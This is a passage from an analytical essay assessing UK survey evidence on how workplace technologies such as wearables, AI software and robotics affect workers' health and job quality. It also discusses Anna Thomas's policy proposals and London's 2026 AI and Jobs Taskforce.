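The Pissarides Review, which IFOW ran with Imperial College London and Warwick Business School, produced better evidence than the USDAW survey. One team surveyed several thousand UK workers in 2023, and another surveyed about 1,000 firms. Thomas led the Review's chapter on automation and policy but did not write its three main worker studies. All three use the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

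The survey drew its participants from an online market research panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, gender, education, employment type and region (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Analysing the distribution of capabilities in the UK workforce amidst technological change*). Nobody joined the panel to complain about technology at work, so it avoids the main weakness of the USDAW survey. People who take surveys online may still be more at ease with computers than other workers, and weighting by age or region cannot correct for that.

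The researchers asked how often people interacted with four kinds of technology in a typical working week: digital tools such as laptops and messaging, wearables and sensors, AI software, and robotics or other automated equipment. They also ran focus groups with 84 workers for the Institute for the Future of Work's *Taking work or changing work*.

### Health and job quality

In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers’ quality of life?* (2024), Magdalena Soffia and three colleagues compared nearly 5,000 workers' use of technology with their scores on EQ-5D-3L. This standard health questionnaire has five dimensions (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression) with three levels each, which makes 243 possible health states. Each state has a score that reflects how the British public values it, with full health at 1 and death at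 0. Researchers have used EQ-5D to study work before, for example among 2,238 female shift workers in Korea, according to *The EuroQol-5D questionnaires*.

People who often used laptops, phones and messaging had better quality of life than those who did not. Quality of life was worse among people who often used wearables, AI software or robotics, most clearly among women aged 35 to 49. The Institute for the Future of Work charts these differences in the Review's final report but does not give their size in the text. It adds that it did not expect technology alone to change quality of life substantially.

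*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, an outside study of over 8,000 employees in the EU, also points to a small effect. It reports a weak negative association between AI at work and wellbeing. Its definition of exposure includes algorithmic allocation and automated tracking, so the study comes closer to measuring algorithmic management than the British survey does. The researchers expected AI to harm wellbeing by putting workers under strain, but their data did not support that explanation.

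Soffia's team also asked whether technology had changed 18 aspects of people's jobs in recent years. Many respondents saw no change, but 43.6% of all respondents said technology had increased surveillance, and 41.3% said it had given them more opportunity to communicate with colleagues. The table shows which changes frequent users of each technology were more likely to report. The shares of users come from Canadian HR Reporter's *Why some tech has negative outcomes for employee wellbeing* and the Review's final report.

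| Technology | Frequent users | Quality of life | Reported improvements | Reported harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tools | 61% | Higher | Learning, choice of where to work, use of own ideas | Worse career prospects |
| Wearables and sensors | 20% | Lower | Pay, regular hours, fairer evaluation, career prospects | Fear of job loss, repetitive tasks, heavier workload, safety risks, antisocial hours, monitoring |
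| AI software | 21% | Lower | Pay, decision-making power, use of own ideas, career prospects | Fear of job loss |
| Robotics | 24% | Lower | Pay, regular hours, fairer evaluation, career prospects | Fear of job loss |

The wearables row best fits the argument of *The Amazonian Era*, because it combines monitoring with work intensification. A sales representative with a tracker in his van told a focus group that he felt watched, "like they could see me going to McDonald's". He got used to it, but he still had to account for his time and felt less free to plan his day.

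In the row for AI software, workers reported more decision-making power. They should have reported less if the software were taking decisions away from them. Most of them were probably using AI as a tool.

Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues (2024), in *From technology exposure to job quality*, attribute these workers' lower quality of life to persistent job insecurity, which they conclude cancels out many of the potential gains. They also found little support for the promise that AI and automation would relieve people of routine work. Thomas is a co-author of the briefing on this study, *What impact does exposure to workplace technologies have* (Soffia, Skordis and colleagues, 2024), which repeats both conclusions. The Review's final report more cautiously calls insecurity a "plausible explanation" for the lower scores. To show that insecurity was the cause, researchers would at least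 need to check whether the gap in quality of life shrinks among people who feel equally secure.

If the explanation is right, it is awkward for Thomas, because the fear of losing a job seems to cause much of the harm in her own institute's survey. She can fairly reply that security is part of good work and that people can suffer from this fear for years without losing their jobs. But in that case, an employer could not remove the harm just by setting easier targets.

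### What people are able to do and be

In a January 2025 study, Xia and colleagues measure capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be. They give the example of an employee whose firm introduces new invoicing software. She may feel stressed and work longer hours while she learns it, so her wellbeing score would fall, even if she had freely chosen the change and expected it to improve her job.

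The ICECAP-A questionnaire measures how far people feel they can be settled, have love and support, be independent, achieve things and enjoy life. The 5,368 employees surveyed averaged 0.772 on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 1. Managers and senior officials averaged 0.818, and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, averaged 0.714.

Xia and colleagues report their technology results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a high score among people who use a technology with the odds among people who don't. They held occupation, industry and several other characteristics constant.

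- **Digital tools:** users had higher odds of feeling independent (1.42).
- **Wearables:** users had lower odds of feeling independent (0.77) but higher odds of feeling settled (1.28) and of achieving things (1.37).

No technology was significantly associated with love and support or with enjoyment. If 80% of people who don't use wearables feel independent (odds of 4 to 1), an odds ratio of 0.77 would mean that about 75% of users do (odds of 3.08 to 1), which is a noticeable but not dramatic difference.

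The "autonomy" item in ICECAP-A covers independence in life generally. A warehouse picker who lives alone and pays her own bills could truthfully report being completely independent, even if a wrist device directed every step of her shift. The result for wearables is therefore only indirect evidence about control over work.

### Using AI software and being managed by it

These studies show that some technologies and outcomes are correlated, which could have several explanations. Wearables and scanners are common in warehouses, where people lift heavy boxes. Pain is one of the five dimensions of EQ-5D-3L, so warehouse workers could score badly because of the lifting. Controlling for occupation and industry helps, but jobs within an occupation also differ. The Institute for the Future of Work acknowledges that without data on the same workers over time, it is hard to tell whether the harms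 will fade as people get used to new systems. It thinks anxiety might fade, but that monitoring and intensification probably won't unless somebody changes how the systems work.

A health questionnaire could also miss real harm from a change at work. It has only three levels for anxiety, so someone who becomes a little more anxious under a new target may still tick the same box. A worker in good health can have a dull, closely supervised job and still score 1.

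The biggest difficulty is that the researchers asked about interaction with technology, and algorithmic management often involves no such interaction. A shop assistant whose rota comes from forecasting software may never use that software. The categories also don't separate technology that workers use from technology that manages them. Handheld scanners count as robotics, security cameras as wearables and self-checkouts as AI software. An office worker whose laptop records her keystrokes would count as a user of digital tools, the group with better quality of life.

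The fieldwork ran from 22 May to 30 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Few employers had built generative AI into everyday work by then, so the findings mostly describe older systems.

Soffia's explanations connect the results to management. She told Canadian HR Reporter that workers can feel that machines now set their productivity targets and that employers often fill the time saved with more work. A fabric technician in one focus group said the workload grew as people got faster. These accounts make it plausible that management contributes to the difference in health, but the survey does not show how much.

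### Do outcomes depend on choices?

Thomas draws her main conclusion in "Remodelling Automation", the chapter she led in the Review's final report. She and her co-authors argue that technology's effects depend on choices at three levels: how much room jobs give people to use their abilities, which of the seven types of automation firms pursue, and how governments shape the funding, skills and institutions around them. They reject the ideas that technology will transform work in a predetermined way and that it will solve the country's problems by itself.

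The strongest evidence for this is that similar technologies have had different results in different places. In one of the Review's eleven case studies, a manufacturer of vehicle safety equipment introduced a robot to work alongside its welders. Their work became safer, they gained more control over their shifts, and they spent more time on non-routine production. The firm had redesigned their roles around the robot, whereas another firm could have bought the same robot and hired lower-paid staff to feed it.

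James Hayton of Warwick Business School led the survey of firms, which tested the idea on a larger scale. His team questioned senior executives at 1,012 firms with at least 20 employees and deliberately included more medium and large firms than a random sample would. In the previous three years, 79% had adopted AI, robotic or automated software for a cognitive task. A firm counted as an adopter if it had introduced a single system, which helps explain why the figure is so high when only about a fifth of workers often used AI software.

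Among executives whose firms had adopted technology, 69% thought it improved job quality and only 5% thought it reduced job quality. Workers' answers were much more mixed. Executives may not see the extra work that a system creates, and the researchers asked them partly about effects they expected. Such forecasts may be unreliable, because in its case studies the Institute for the Future of Work found leaders poorly equipped to predict how a new system would disrupt work.

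The most important result for Thomas is that firms with more high-involvement practices reported more positive effects on both job quality and the number of jobs. Through these practices, firms inform, consult and train workers and give them a say in changes.

The worker survey results are consistent with this. Xia and colleagues found higher capability scores among people who had received training from their employer, had access to a union or staff forum, or thought their employer cared about its staff. The link between scores and thinking the employer cared was stronger among users of wearables, AI software and robotics. However, access to a union made no significant difference for users of wearables, the group with the most complaints about monitoring. Xia and colleagues also do not list works councils or joint consultative committees, the bodies most directly concerned with consultation,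 among the factors associated with higher scores.

A profitable firm with competent managers can afford to train people and can also choose good software and install it properly, so consultation might have little to do with the result. Hayton's team took account of size, sector, competitive pressure and outside support, but their list of measures does not include profits or the general quality of management. The same executive also described both the firm's practices and their effects, and someone proud of the firm will tend to rate both highly. The worker survey has a similar problem, since a contented person may think better of both their life and their employer.

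A fairer test would follow firms over time. A retailer could introduce the same scheduling software in 40 shops and let staff help design the rules in 20 of them, chosen at random. If work improved only in those 20, the quality of the retailer's management could not explain the difference.

Hayton's survey also complicates the claim that technology's effects on job quality are a matter of choice. In regions with below-average education and digital infrastructure, firms that thought more highly of new technology tended to report worse effects on job quality, while in better-equipped regions such firms tended to report better ones. Even if technology does not determine the outcome, employers may not control it, since they cannot choose their local schools. Thomas and her co-authors allow for this by including government in their account. This makes their claim more accurate but harder to test,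 because almost any result can be traced to somebody's choice if the choices of past governments count.

In 2026 the Institute for the Future of Work and Digit, a research centre on digital technology at work, extended the argument in three papers on institutions. The two organisations argue that good personnel policies and worker voice can help new technology raise pay and make moving between jobs easier, especially for the lowest paid. They call institutions the "decisive factor" in whether innovation spreads prosperity or entrenches inequality. The earlier surveys do not justify the word "decisive", and "important" would be safer, because employers with unions and good personnel policies may be larger and pay more anyway.

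### What Thomas wants done

Thomas and her co-authors want employers to identify and involve the people a system will affect as early as possible, anticipate its effects, and keep monitoring those effects so that somebody can intervene. An algorithmic impact assessment makes these steps a procedure. Before buying the repair-scheduling software in the earlier example, the employer would have to ask how it would affect the engineer who needs 60 minutes per repair. She would probably notice before anyone else that the schedule left her no break, and could tell the employer.

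IFOW has also proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require companies and public bodies to assess the effects of algorithmic systems in advance, disclose the results and act on them. The cross-party group behind *The New Frontier* supported the proposal in 2021. By December 2026, Britain had neither such an Act nor a general law on AI. Data protection law already requires employers to assess high-risk uses of personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, but workers can still contest significant ones and ask for a person to intervene.

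The argument for a legal duty is that good intentions have not been enough. The Institute for the Future of Work cites a 2021 IBM survey in which nearly 75% of executives ranked AI ethics as important, but fewer than 20% strongly agreed that their firm's practice matched its principles. Firms also struggle to get information from their software suppliers, and a legal duty would give them a reason to insist on it.

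However, the surveys cannot show that a legal duty would work, because they cover firms that mostly chose to involve their workers. A firm that consults because it has to may do so badly. It could hold one meeting, file the assessment and leave the targets as they were. The duty to act on the results is therefore the most important part of the proposal and the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how much harm to autonomy or health is too much.

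### London's AI and Jobs Taskforce

Thomas's latest work focuses more on which jobs AI could change or remove. The London AI and Jobs Taskforce, with research by IFOW, reported in July 2026 after three months' work. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026), just over half of London's employment is in occupations with relatively high exposure to AI but an above-average capacity to adapt. About 600,000 Londoners work in occupations with higher exposure and less capacity to adapt. They are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are disproportionately women and tend to earn less than the London average.

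Thomas said the first rung of the career ladder was narrowing, "but this is not destiny". She said the research mapped routes from at-risk jobs into good work, which would require changes to policies on AI, business and skills. The figure of 600,000 describes vulnerability and is not a forecast of job losses.

Sadiq Khan accepted three main recommendations. One is an early-warning system for changes in the labour market, and another will bring employers and young Londoners together to design new jobs and career paths. The third, the London AI at Work Partnership, is closest to Thomas's earlier work. Through it, employers, workers and educators are to redesign jobs together instead of simply automating existing ones.

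The Mayor of London's announcement gives no budget for the Partnership. Of the £30 million in the announcement's title, £12 million is for helping small and medium-sized businesses use AI, and nearly all the rest is for careers advice and support for young people. The announcement does not specify whether employers must join the Partnership or what happens if workers and managers disagree about a redesign.

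This shifts the emphasis considerably from *The Amazonian Era*, which was mainly about targets, monitoring and penalties, none of which the three recommendations deal with directly. An administrator among the 600,000 is more likely to worry about software doing her job than about software timing her work. Thomas and her co-authors had suggested in "Remodelling Automation" that hidden changes within jobs were happening faster and more often than displacement, and they criticised forecasts that count only the tasks machines could take over. The Taskforce answers part of that criticism by considering people's capacity to adapt as well as their exposure.

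The change partly reflects the Taskforce's remit, which was AI and jobs, and Thomas was its deputy chair, not its sole author. Her principles have changed less than her subject, since access to work was already the first principle of the Good Work Charter and she still wants workers to take part in decisions about technology. But the three recommendations would do little to slow the rise in a London warehouse packer's target unless her employer joined the Partnership and agreed to discuss it.
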